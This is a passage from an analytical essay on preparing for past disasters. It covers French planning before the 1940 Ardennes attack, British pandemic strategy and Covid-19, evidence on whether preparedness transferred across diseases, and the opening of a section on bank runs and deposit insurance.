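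Frieser and Shuster disagree more directly. According to the publisher's description of *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (Frieser, 2013), both sides' campaign plans were sound and France's defeat was not preordained. Shuster thinks Gamelin's plan had largely decided the outcome before the fighting began, and that doctrine only made things worse. Their disagreement depends on what a reserve near Reims would have achieved. Shuster believes an Ardennes contingency plan could have produced a very different outcome. But even after Georges realised where the main attack was, he expected it to turn south-east, behind the Maginot Line. It turned west, so even a well-placed reserve might have gone to the wrong place. A reserve would probably have improved French chances a good deal without making the army any quicker.

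This was a scenario mismatch only if the French plan would have worked against the attack Gamelin expected, and there is fairly good evidence that it would have. French mechanised divisions held their own against German tanks at Hannut and Gembloux, in central Belgium. According to HistoryNet, the old German plan might have ended in outright defeat for Germany. Varley is more cautious, saying only that it would have been less immediately disastrous for France. But parts of the French plan were also poorly executed and failed even in the north. The French found almost none of the prepared defences they expected near Gembloux, and the Dutch and Belgian frontier forces gave way quickly.

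Given what Gamelin knew in 1939, the original bet on Belgium seems defensible, but the Breda variant does not. Georges had foreseen the Ardennes attack, and Gamelin could have covered against it by keeping an army where it already was. He moved that army in the hope of gaining ten Dutch divisions, which the Germans soon overwhelmed.

### How far this was the last war again

The Maginot Line is a weaker example of preparing for the last war than its fame suggests. Germany's invasion through Belgium in 1914 surely influenced French expectations, but the Germans were also planning to come that way again, so the French were not giving the precedent too much weight. An attack at Sedan also had precedents. Germany won a major victory over France there in 1870, and in August 1914, according to Frieser, the German Fourth Army built its first bridge over the Meuse at almost exactly the spot that the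 tanks would use in 1940. Studying the last war more carefully would have given French planners a reason to guard that crossing.

The saying better fits what French commanders expected about speed. In the First World War, breakthroughs slowed as troops tired and outran their supplies, which gave the defender time to close the gap. French commanders expected the same in 1940, even after the Germans had crossed the Meuse. They had more recent evidence from Poland, which Germany had just beaten in a few weeks with tanks and aircraft. Weapons and Warfare's *The Weygand Plan* quotes Huntziger's reaction in October 1939: "Poland is Poland . . . Here we are in France." The two countries did differ in real ways, and this is only one general's remark. Still, it is consistent with bias, which would lead commanders to discount a foreign war while relying on memories of their own.

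In one respect, the French would have done better to copy the last war more closely. Gué points out that in 1918 French commanders prepared for a German offensive by building defences in depth and keeping about 40 of roughly 100 divisions in reserve. The commanders of 1940 thought they were improving on that method, but they gave up the reserve it depended on.

### How a defence changes the attack

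An opponent who can see a defence will compare the possible routes of attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would succeed 20 per cent of the time in the well-guarded north and 40 per cent of the time in the thinly guarded south. The attacker goes south. Adding troops in the north to cut the chance there to 10 per cent achieves nothing, because the attacker still goes south and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Moving troops from north to south helps until the chances are equal. If the defender moves any more, the attacker will go north.

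This calculation does not depend on where earlier invasions came from. Even if nine out of ten had come through the north, the attacker would still do better in the south. A defender who guards each route in proportion to how often enemies have used it may therefore leave the best opening where attacks have been rarest.

Allied defenses redirected the German attack of 1940 in two steps. The Maginot Line made an attack across the German border unattractive and left Belgium as the better route, as the French intended. The Allied deployment then made central Belgium unattractive as well, which left the poorly guarded Ardennes. Manstein later said that the Germans had simply attacked the enemy's weakest point. The Ardennes would have had some appeal anyway, but French choices had made it the weakest point.

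The Germans could also see much of this. Hitler knew from intercepted French signals that invading the Low Countries would draw the Allied armies forward. When aerial photographs seemed to show many bunkers above Sedan, some German commanders doubted they should attack there. A specialist then studied the photographs and found that most of the bunkers were only half built. Finished bunkers, or even convincing fakes, might have changed the decision to attack at Sedan.

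The defence also made the alternative attack more rewarding, because the further the Allies advanced into Belgium, the more troops the Germans could trap by reaching the coast behind them. This is worse than leaving a gap, and it happens only with a deliberate opponent, since lenders who move outside bank regulation are not trying to make the regulator's position worse.

Even so, the Ardennes was a bad route for tanks, with long traffic jams that Allied aircraft could have attacked if they had found them in time. Forcing the Germans to use it would have helped the Allies if they had had a force ready to stop them at the other end. A central reserve can go to whichever route the attacker chooses, so the attacker gains less by finding the weakest one, but only if commanders recognise the attack early and move the reserve faster than the attacker advances.

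## Influenza plans and the coronavirus of 2020

When health planners prepare for the wrong pandemic, the cause is either bad luck or the way they chose their scenario, because a virus, unlike the German army in 1940, cannot study a country's defences and look for a way round them. British planners had the wrong scenario in 2009, when the mistake mostly cost money, and again in 2020.

### The mild pandemic of 2009

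In late 2003 a new strain of bird flu called H5N1 emerged, and the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that another pandemic was likely. British officials had H5N1 in mind when they published a national plan in 2007, and thought a pandemic would most likely start in South East Asia, the Middle East or Africa. Instead, in April 2009, Mexico and the United States confirmed cases of a new H1N1 virus, soon known as swine flu. It was mild for most people, and the UK recorded 457 deaths.

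Hine (2010), in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, judged both assumptions reasonable even though they turned out to be false. Much of the preparation still worked because the virus was influenza. The government had enough antiviral drugs for half the population, and it had "sleeping contracts" with vaccine makers that took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic. According to Williams (2010) in Public Finance, the response cost £1.2 billion, more than half of which the government had spent preparing for a pandemic. One vaccine supplier had refused a break clause, so ministers had less room to cut their order when one dose per person proved sufficient.

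The mildness of the virus also made the early evidence harder to interpret. Modellers had prepared for a severe disease, but many people caught swine flu without symptoms, so nobody knew how many had been infected or what share of them died. On 27 April ministers learned of 149 deaths among 878 reported cases in Mexico, or 17 per cent, though laboratories had confirmed swine flu in only 18 of those deaths. Three weeks later the government's scientific advisers put the death rate near the bottom of a range from 0.2 to 1.4 per cent. The estimate in Hallett's report is 0.01 to 0.02 per cent.

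During the pandemic the government published a "reasonable worst case" of 65,000 deaths. England's chief medical officer explained that the figure was for planning, but many people understood it as a forecast. Hine also heard the objection that the planners had set every feature of the pandemic at its own reasonable worst, which made the combination far less likely than any one of them. If three independent features each had a 10 per cent chance of being that bad, the chance of all three together would be 1 in 1,000. The features of a real virus may be linked, which would make the combination more likely. Hine recommended that officials reconsider the term "reasonable worst case", but they kept it.

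She called the response "highly satisfactory" but noted that such a mild pandemic had not fully tested several parts of the plan. By 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed the UK was among the best-prepared countries in the world.

### Two scenarios with nothing between them

The Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* was the UK's only pandemic strategy when Covid-19 arrived. Officials derived its worst case from the influenza pandemics and seasonal influenza of the twentieth century. In that case, up to half the population would fall ill, in one or more waves lasting 15 weeks, and up to 2.5 per cent of those who fell ill would die.

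The national risk assessments, which covered every kind of civil emergency, used similar proportions. If 30 million people fall ill and 2.5 per cent of them die, there are 750,000 deaths, which is the figure in the 2014 and 2016 assessments. The assessments also included a second scenario, for any new infectious disease other than influenza. Hallett compares the two, counting as casualties the people whom a disease harms but does not kill:

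| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 50% of the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 50% (30 million) | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 50% (32.8 million) | 200 | 2,000 |

In 2019, the influenza scenario had 4,100 times as many deaths as the other scenario. Officials had no scenario for a pandemic caused by a new disease other than influenza.

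The small figures came from SARS, which infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002–03 and killed 774. The UK had four cases and no deaths. In 2013 an expert committee advised the Department of Health that another new respiratory disease was likely, but that it could not yet estimate how likely, or how bad the disease would be. The department then used SARS as its only model, which Hallett calls a significant error. Few people caught SARS without showing symptoms, so health workers could find and isolate those who were infectious. The 2019 scenario therefore assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Its low death toll depended on that assumption, and the assessment included no version in which contact tracing failed.

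Officials expected the influenza scenario to represent pandemics in general, and the department intended people to adapt the 2011 Strategy to other diseases. For smaller outbreaks, the risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 referred repeatedly to a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for this plan but never received it, and Hallett is not satisfied that it existed. She received only interim plans for SARS, from 2003, and for MERS, another coronavirus, from 2014. Each belonged to a single health agency and did not cover the country's wider response.

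Influenza was still a sensible first choice. Experts across the Western world considered it the greatest threat of its kind, and Hallett agrees that it still is. In 2018 a senior health official put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 per cent a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. A count starting before 1900 could have included the "Russian flu" of 1889–94, which killed about 132,000 people in the UK. Scientists are unsure whether it was influenza or a coronavirus, so considering it might have made planners less confident that the next pandemic would be influenza.

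### Planning to cope with the deaths

The 2007 plan assumed that nobody could keep a pandemic out of the UK or stop it spreading there. Borders would stay open and mass gatherings would continue. In 2009 officials called their first measures "containment", but aimed only to slow the virus.

The 2011 Strategy kept this outlook. Planners were to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst three. That would mean 5,000 to 7,500 extra deaths a day during those three weeks, in a country where about 1,650 people die on an ordinary day. The 2014 risk assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has published in part, scaled a similar total to local areas. Planners for an area with 700,000 people were to consider preparing for about 3,000 extra deaths.

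Governments can try to reduce such a toll through mitigation or suppression. Mitigation uses limited measures to delay and flatten the peak, so that hospitals receive patients over a longer period, although a similar number of people eventually catch the disease. Suppression cuts infections so much that the epidemic shrinks, and most people avoid infection at least for a time. According to Hallett, the strategy did not adequately consider either approach, though she approves of its broader aims, which included limiting harm to society and the economy as well as to health.

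On 23 March 2020 the government ordered people to stay at home, a step that Hallett describes as previously unimaginable. By her account, the government had "virtually abandoned" the strategy as soon as it faced the pandemic. Because nobody had planned for a lockdown, ministers had no prior study of what one would cost. The economy shrank by 25 per cent between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. Two years later, a government board found that officials still had no full assessment of the risks of such measures.

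### What the exercises found

Officials had several chances to discover these problems beforehand. Winter Willow, an influenza exercise held in early 2007 with over 5,000 participants, revealed difficulties with distributing antivirals and handling large numbers of deaths. Hine found that both were still problems in 2009.

Exercise Alice, in February 2016, rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which had spread through South Korean hospitals the year before. Participants wanted more work on protective equipment, on tracing patients' contacts, and on when to quarantine people rather than ask them to self-isolate. Ministers faced all of these questions in 2020. But Alice covered an outbreak of limited size, and officials did not then plan for a coronavirus pandemic. When Covid-19 came, the UK still lacked a test, trace and isolate system that it could expand quickly.

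In October 2016 Exercise Cygnus tested the UK's response to severe influenza over three days. The UK had prepared for this disaster, but the official report concluded that its plans and capabilities were not sufficient. The government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in 2017, and officials drafted emergency legislation. By the time of the pandemic they had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations, partly because preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away. In February 2018 the board recognised that officials needed to clarify whom they meant by "vulnerable individuals", but Hallett found that they did too little about it.

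The follow-up to Cygnus was mostly about influenza. Finishing it would have helped in 2020 with problems common to any pandemic, such as a shortage of care for the sick, but it would not have produced the testing system needed that year.

### Virus, doctrine or capacity

The simplest explanation for what went wrong is that planners chose the wrong virus. The antivirals and vaccine contracts were for influenza and were no use against a coronavirus. Otherwise, Covid-19 was quite similar to pandemic influenza. Both were respiratory diseases and, unlike SARS, infected many people without causing symptoms.

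Covid-19 was also no deadlier than the planners had imagined. Hallett's report estimates that it killed 0.67 to 1.18 per cent of the people it infected. If half of the UK's 67 million people had caught it, about 224,000 to 395,000 would have died. Uncontrolled spread would probably have infected more than half, but even twice those figures would not exceed the influenza worst case. So the government probably abandoned its strategy because ministers were unwilling to accept deaths on the scale that people had been told to cope with, not because the virus exceeded the scenario.

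Matt Hancock, the health secretary from 2018 to 2021, made a version of this argument. He told the Inquiry that the planning "doctrine" was wrong because it took mass illness for granted and ignored what might prevent it, which he considered a bigger error than the focus on influenza. Hancock had been responsible for the strategy for a year and a half before the pandemic, so he had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited. But Jeremy Hunt, his predecessor, agreed with him. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He thought planners had paid too little attention to stopping a pandemic, but that they also needed a practical plan in case they could not stop one.

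Documents from before the pandemic also support Hancock. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that officials did not consistently use the risk assessment to decide how to prevent emergencies. He raised the point twice more in 2014. His warning was about risk planning in general, so it would have applied whichever virus came.

Officials made this error easier by leaving the effect of any response out of their worst case. They did so because the effect would depend on the virus and was hard to predict. This is a reasonable way to measure a danger, since a forecast that assumes a successful response can hide how much depends on it. But the figure then became the basis for deciding how many deaths to plan for. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist who advised the government, attributed the failure of doctrine to the use of a largely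 unmitigated scenario.

The choice of virus is also connected to the doctrine, because the planners expected to stop a new disease like SARS by tracing contacts and gave up only on stopping influenza. They had some reason to treat influenza differently, since it usually passes from one person to the next within about three days, which leaves little time to find contacts. If they had worked through a large coronavirus outbreak, they might have asked sooner how much tracing and isolation could achieve. They were probably also too pessimistic about influenza. Seasonal influenza almost disappeared from the UK in the winter of 2020–21, when Covid-19 restrictions kept people apart. A new strain would be harder to suppress because fewer people would be immune, but that winter is evidence against treating its spread as inevitable.

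The remaining explanation is that the UK had too little capacity, whatever its plans. Its health services were strained, and Clare Bambra and Michael Marmot, who advised the Inquiry on health inequalities, reported that improvements in health had stalled and that the health of the poorest people was getting worse. These problems would have made any pandemic deadlier. A better choice of scenario would not have added hospital staff or made people healthier, although planners preparing for suppression would have seen the need for laboratories and contact tracers.

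Doctrine seems to be the most important of the three, because it determined what officials thought they needed to build. This is a judgement about planning, but estimating how many lives a better doctrine would have saved would require comparing the UK with countries that had one, including those in East Asia with recent experience of SARS or MERS.

### Whether the strategy would have handled severe influenza

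Cygnus and the government's own documents give reason to doubt that the UK could have handled even the pandemic it had planned for. Local planners were to prepare for 28 to 42 per cent of the 750,000 deaths in the worst case. In the 2016 risk assessment, part of which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has published, officials wrote that anything close to the full number would require national support. The Department of Health also warned of "step changes" in the response, including national contingency measures.

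Hine told ministers in 2010 that they would have to consider whether to pay for coping with the full worst case. The lower figure for local planners suggests that ministers decided against paying, or at least postponed the decision.

Hospitals would have struggled as well. The strategy's figures imply that between 335,000 and 1.3 million people would need hospital care, and it acknowledged that critical care might be "overwhelmed". Antivirals would have helped some of these patients, but vaccines might have come too late for most of them. In 2009 the UK confirmed its first cases on 27 April and began vaccinating on 21 October, about 25 weeks later, whereas the strategy allowed for a wave lasting only 15 weeks. A pandemic with several waves, like that of 2009, would have left more time to vaccinate.

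The UK would probably have done better against severe influenza than against Covid-19, because it had influenza drugs and a head start on vaccines. But it seems unlikely that it would have coped. Ministers might well have abandoned the strategy then too, once they saw thousands of extra deaths a day.

### Whether officials could have planned for more

Katharine Hammond defended the risk assessments by citing her office's limited capacity and arguing that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. Officials relied on identifying the capabilities they would need and adapting them quickly in an emergency.

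She was right that planners need to limit the list. Scientists think about 750,000 undescribed viruses in mammals and birds could infect people and cause epidemics. But viruses spread by only a few routes, such as breath, touch, blood and insect bites, and Whitty and other scientists told the Inquiry that planners should consider every route. A scenario for each would have added only a few to the list. Planners can also adapt only the capabilities they already have, and the UK had no large-scale contact tracing.

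Hallett recommended that planners use a range of scenarios that represents the different kinds of pandemic, and give less weight to how likely each one is. The first recommendation is convincing, but the second is harder to apply because likelihood is one of the few ways to decide which scenarios to leave out. Officials didn't need to change their rules to include a coronavirus pandemic. In 2014 and 2016 they excluded only risks with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in the next five years. Two dangerous coronaviruses had emerged in the ten years to 2012, so a coronavirus pandemic would almost certainly have qualified.

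Hallett again cited SARS and MERS in rejecting some witnesses' description of Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. She accepted that no government can foresee every emergency, and that elected politicians should decide how to divide limited money. She did not estimate what the extra scenarios would cost, but argued that the cost of the pandemic far outweighed the cost of preparing properly.

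### British planning since the pandemic

In 2021 the government replaced the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board with one that covered a broad range of pandemics, and the 2022 risk assessment included more general scenarios. But the notice on the Department of Health and Social Care's *Responding to a UK flu pandemic* (2011) shows that the old strategy was not replaced until March 2026, six years after ministers had stopped following it.

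Before then, in autumn 2025, officials had held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in UK history, according to HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*. Every government department, the devolved governments and local emergency planners responded to the spread of a simulated pathogen.

Early findings from Pegasus went into the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (2026). The strategy's principles apply to the whole UK, but its actions cover only England and run until 2030. In the UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, ministers presented the £1 billion as backing for those actions. The UK government (2026) also recognised the risk of planning only for a repeat of the last disaster, and wrote that it was "not just preparing for the pandemic we just had".

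That is the right aim, but the 2011 Strategy was also supposed to be adaptable. The new one will be better if officials have built capabilities that work against several kinds of disease and can find the staff to run them. The Faculty of Public Health, a professional body, called the strategy an important step forward but asked for clearer governance and a sustained workforce (FPH, 2026). The government plans to publish the full findings from Pegasus in winter 2026.

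## How much preparation carries over to a different disaster

A preparation that would avert harm worth *V* in the disaster it was meant for would avert *tV* in a different one, where *t* is its transfer. Transfer usually lies between 0 and 1, but it can be negative, as with the levee that traps water.

Pandemic preparations vary widely in how much they carry over. Influenza antivirals are almost no help in a coronavirus pandemic, because the usual ones block an enzyme that the new virus does not have. Surveillance carries over much better. If doctors already send in swabs from patients with flu symptoms, laboratories can check the same swabs for a new virus once a test exists. Networks for running drug trials also carry over. In 2020 British researchers used an existing one in NHS hospitals for the RECOVERY trial, which found within months that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths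 among patients who needed oxygen.

Guidance can have negative transfer, meaning that *t* is negative and people do worse than they would with no guidance. Early in 2020 the WHO and many health ministries gave advice suited to a virus that spreads mainly through surfaces and through droplets that soon fall to the ground. The new virus also spread through fine particles that linger in indoor air. A person who followed the advice by disinfecting the shopping, then sat two metres from friends in a closed room, may have felt safer than they were. But the advice also kept people apart, so its overall effect could have been positive.

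With invented numbers, a plan that includes all of these might look like this:

| Preparation | Deaths averted in an influenza pandemic | Deaths averted in a coronavirus pandemic | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirals | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Surveillance and trial networks | 5,000 | 4,000 | 0.8 |
| Guidance on how the virus spreads | 2,000 | −500 | −0.25 |
| Whole plan | 27,000 | 3,500 | 0.13 |

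If the effects are additive, the whole plan has a transfer of 0.13. The networks carry over well, but antivirals lower the figure because they account for most of the plan's value.

### Whether better-prepared countries did better

Nobody can fill in such a table for a real country, because the severe influenza pandemic it planned for never came. Researchers can only check whether better-prepared countries did better against Covid-19, and the result is evidence about *tV*, not about *t* alone. If they did no better, their preparations may have transferred badly, or may have been of little use even against influenza.

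Most of these studies use the Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. It gave each of 195 countries a score out of 100 for its capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks of any disease, and for broader conditions such as political stability. The United States came first with 83.5 and the UK second with 77.9. The average was about 40.

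In an early test, *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 rich countries on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to 15 May 2020. Countries ranked higher in the index tended to do worse, with a rank correlation of −0.41. On that ranking of pandemic performance, the US came 32nd and the UK 35th. The recovery figures were unusable, since they put New Zealand's rate at 124 per cent and the UK's at 0.45 per cent. But the UK also had 495 deaths per million people by then, while South Korea had 5.

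Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that index scores did not help to predict deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. Age did help, and each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10 per cent more deaths.

These studies were also done very early in the pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and the UK for longer. At first, countries with higher scores had more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had fewer deaths (−0.55). One likely reason for the early correlation is that countries with high scores tend to be rich and well connected by air, so the virus reached them sooner.

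### Why age and missing deaths matter

Suppose a disease kills 1 in 1,000 people under 65 and 20 in 1,000 over 65. A country where 20 per cent of people are over 65 would lose 4.8 people per 1,000, and one where 3 per cent are over 65 would lose about 1.6. If good preparation saved a quarter of those lives in the older country, its death rate would still be 3.6 per 1,000, more than twice that of the younger one. Rich countries tend to have both older populations and higher index scores, so comparing raw death rates makes preparation look harmful.

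Under-reporting biases the comparison in the same direction, because a country with few tests and poor death records reports few Covid-19 deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for each problem in turn. A 10 per cent higher index score was associated with a 3 per cent higher reported death rate 300 days after a country's first case. After correction for missing deaths, the same difference in score was associated with a 7 per cent lower death rate, and after a further correction for age, a 10 per cent lower one. The last result is borderline significant, and the other two are not significant.

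The best-known study to find a benefit is by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They covered 183 countries and used excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. For each country they calculated

ratio = excess deaths / Σ (*uᵢ* × *pᵢ*)

where *uᵢ* is the US Covid-19 death rate in age group *i* and *pᵢ* is the number of people in that age group in the country. The sum is the number of deaths the country would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate.

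The correlation between index score and excess deaths was 0.11 before adjusting for age and −0.39 afterwards. When Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for income, the excess-death ratio was 0.21 lower for each extra 5 points on the index, or about 12 per cent of the world average of 1.79.

However, the excess death figures came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. The link disappeared when estimates from the WHO or The Economist were used. For countries scoring below 40 on the index, IHME's figures were generally two to three times the WHO's. Almost all the figures for sub-Saharan Africa and Asia come from statistical models, because the death records are missing, so the result depends on how many unrecorded deaths the models estimate for poorly prepared countries. Ledesma and colleagues argue that the other two estimates rely too heavily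 on reported deaths. They may be right, but three of the eight authors worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index, so independent confirmation would be stronger evidence.

Studies that adjust for age and under-reporting do not always find a link. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), an earlier Lancet study of 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusted for both. It also started from IHME estimates, but looked separately at infections per person and the share of infected people who died. Neither had a meaningful association with the index or with the WHO's own preparedness scores.

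It is not clear why the two studies disagree. One reason may be that Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for more factors, including altitude, obesity and smoking. Analysing infection and fatality rates separately could also hide a benefit if preparation reduced each by too little to detect. Excess deaths, unlike counts of Covid-19 deaths, also include people who died of other causes because hospitals were full. The edition of the index is probably not the reason, since Ledesma and colleagues got nearly identical results with the 2019 and 2021 editions.

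Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided modelled deaths by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly records. Across all 59, countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Within the advanced economies, and within the emerging ones, the link was weaker and in most years not statistically significant. Smaller groups make any link harder to detect, but we would also expect a weaker link within each group if the score mostly measured how rich and well run a country is.

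When Ledesma and colleagues switched to the other death estimates, the only category that still predicted fewer deaths was "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness and infrastructure. With IHME's figures, and after allowing for income, they found no clear link between deaths and whether a country had exercised its plans or had an emergency operations centre. The index therefore offers little evidence that specific preparations for a pandemic saved more lives in 2020 than competent government would have saved anyway.

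Defenders of the index reply that it was not designed to predict deaths. It lists a country's resources, which the government may fail to use. Ledesma and colleagues make this point about the United States, where states followed different strategies and early rules delayed testing. The defence is fair, but it also means that a high score offers little reassurance.

### What SARS and MERS did for Taiwan and South Korea

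In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS to South Korea. The virus spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*. At first one government agency did all the testing. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* reports that 17 local government laboratories joined on 30 May, followed by commercial and hospital laboratories in early June. The early shortage of laboratories may have delayed diagnoses, and an undiagnosed patient can infect a whole ward.

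South Korea then changed its rules to let regulators authorise new tests in an emergency within one or two weeks instead of several months, according to *Experiences and Lessons Learned from COVID-19 Pandemic Management*. The government also set up an operations centre that watches for outbreaks around the clock. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* reports that the National Assembly added Article 34-2, on disclosing information during an epidemic, to the Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act. Investigators could also trace contacts through phone-location and card-payment records.

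The testing reforms were useful almost immediately in 2020. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 test in early February, when the country had only a few cases. *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* credits the experience of MERS for how quickly companies developed tests, and reports 633 testing sites and the capacity to test more than 20,000 people a day.

Even so, South Korea had partly prepared for the wrong epidemic. *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* explains that the reforms after MERS focused on infection in hospitals, whereas Covid-19 spread through the wider community and required social distancing. According to *COVID-19 in South Korea*, many Korean experts also thought the preparations were inadequate, partly because the government had not built specialised hospitals for infectious diseases.

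Taiwan had experience with SARS, which caused 668 probable cases and 181 deaths there in 2003, according to *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19*. During that outbreak, some infected travellers concealed their travel history to avoid quarantine. In 2020 officials closed this gap by linking travel records to health records, as *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread* discusses. Taiwan activated its Central Epidemic Command Center on 20 January, the day before it identified its first case, and monitored people in quarantine electronically, according to *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19*. By the end of November it had reported seven COVID-19 deaths.

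Taiwan's preparation for Covid-19 came only partly from SARS. The legal basis for its response, the Communicable Disease Control Act, dates from 1999, four years before SARS. *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis* (Lin, Wu and Wu, 2020) describes the Act as the framework for both Taiwan's regional disease-control network and its central command. Some of the measures that Taiwan did take from SARS probably transferred badly. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* mentions infrared temperature checks at airports, which suit a disease like SARS, where infectious people usually have a fever, but miss people who carry Covid-19 without symptoms.

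### Other explanations for their success

Taiwan is an island, and South Korea might as well be one, because its only land border is closed. Islands did much better in general. Figures for 193 jurisdictions in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* imply that age-adjusted excess mortality was about a third as high on islands as elsewhere. The death rates in Abbey and colleagues show how hard it is to separate geography from experience:

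| Country | Had a large SARS or MERS outbreak | Island, or closed land border | Covid-19 deaths per million by 15 May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Canada | Yes | No | 145 |
| Australia | No | Yes | 4 |
| New Zealand | No | Yes | 4 |
| Slovakia | No | No | 5 |
| UK | No | Yes | 495 |

Australia and New Zealand did as well as South Korea without having had a serious outbreak of either disease, and Canada did much worse despite having had one. Being an island did not protect the UK, which kept its borders open. Slovakia is not an island and had not had a serious outbreak, yet its figure was low at first. The figure later rose, which is another reason to distrust early comparisons. Border policy does not explain all the differences, though, because South Korea did not ban arrivals from China at the start.

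Trust is another possible explanation. Bollyky and colleagues found that countries where people trusted each other had fewer infections. If the link is causal, raising that trust to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40 per cent of infections worldwide. South Koreans were also used to wearing masks against dust and air pollution. But the memory of MERS probably made them more willing to follow health advice, so their cooperation may be partly a result of the earlier epidemic.

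There is better evidence that experience with SARS and MERS improved particular measures against COVID-19 than that it lowered death rates. In South Korea, a shortage of tests in 2015 led to a change in the rules, which allowed tests to be approved quickly in 2020. We don't know how many lives this saved.

Preparing for the last epidemic seems to have been a good idea in Taiwan and South Korea. They had learned from SARS how to find and isolate infected people, and those methods still worked against the next coronavirus. British planners had used SARS mainly to estimate how large an outbreak would be, and their estimate was badly wrong for the new virus.

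### What makes a preparation transfer

The preparations that carried over best in 2020 targeted features that many diseases share. For example, tracing and isolating contacts can slow most infections that pass directly between people, if there is time to find the contacts. An antiviral carries over less well because it depends on the chemistry of one kind of virus.

Being able to make the right thing quickly also helps. South Korea could not have stockpiled a test for a virus nobody had seen, but it could shorten the approval process and have laboratories ready. The disadvantage is delay, because a new test takes weeks and a new vaccine took most of a year, whereas a stockpiled drug is available on the first day if it is the right one. A preparation that is of little use in other disasters can therefore still be worth buying if the disaster it is meant for is likely enough.

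Preparations carry over worst when they rely on an assumption about the disease that nobody checks once it arrives. Airport temperature checks and advice about droplets both have this weakness, and both can do harm by making people feel safe. Surveillance has less of this weakness because its purpose is to find out how the disease behaves.

These conclusions are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Researchers noticed Taiwan and South Korea because both countries did well, and it is easy to find sensible preparations in a country that succeeded. The statistical studies cover up to 183 countries but only one pandemic, so they cannot show whether the same capacities would help against a disease spread by mosquitoes or contaminated water. Testing that would require comparing the same countries across several large, very different epidemics.

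## Bank-run safeguards and the runs outside them

In the financial crisis of 2007–2008, most Americans with ordinary bank accounts left their money where it was, because the government insured it. Most of the money that was pulled out belonged to companies, investment funds and other institutions, which had lent it for a day or a few weeks in markets without such insurance.

### How a run works

Banks promise to repay depositors at any time but lend most of the money for years. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published a model of how this can bring down even a sound bank. The trouble, as Diamond explains in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, is that a bank cannot sell its loans quickly at a good price. Consider an invented bank with 90 depositors, each with $1 in an account:

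| What the bank owns | Amount | What the bank owes | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $20 | Deposits | $90 |
| Loans | $80 | Owners' capital | $10 |

Suppose the borrowers will repay the full $80 if the bank waits, but a buyer today would pay only 60 cents on the dollar. On a normal day up to 20 people want their money, and the cash covers them. If 35 people come, the bank has to sell $25 of loans for $15, which leaves $55 of loans for the other 55 depositors, so everyone gets paid. If more than 35 come, the bank can't repay everyone who waits. If all 90 come at once, it has only $68 to pay them, even after selling every loan, and the last 22 get nothing.

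A depositor who expects fewer than 35 withdrawals should leave the money in, and one who expects many more should rush to withdraw it. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, even though the loans are equally good in both cases. But real panics rarely start without an underlying cause. Covitz, Liang and Suarez (2009), in *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis*, cite evidence that worsening economic conditions predicted the American banking panics of 1863–1914.

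Deposit insurance removes the reason to hurry, because an insured depositor gets $1 whatever the others do. If people believe the promise, the insurer of a sound bank never has to pay. A central bank can also lend the bank $70 against its $80 of loans, so that the bank can pay all 90 depositors without selling anything. But this works only if the loans are good. If borrowers will repay just $60, the bank has $80 in total to cover $90 of deposits, and a central-bank loan only postpones its failure.

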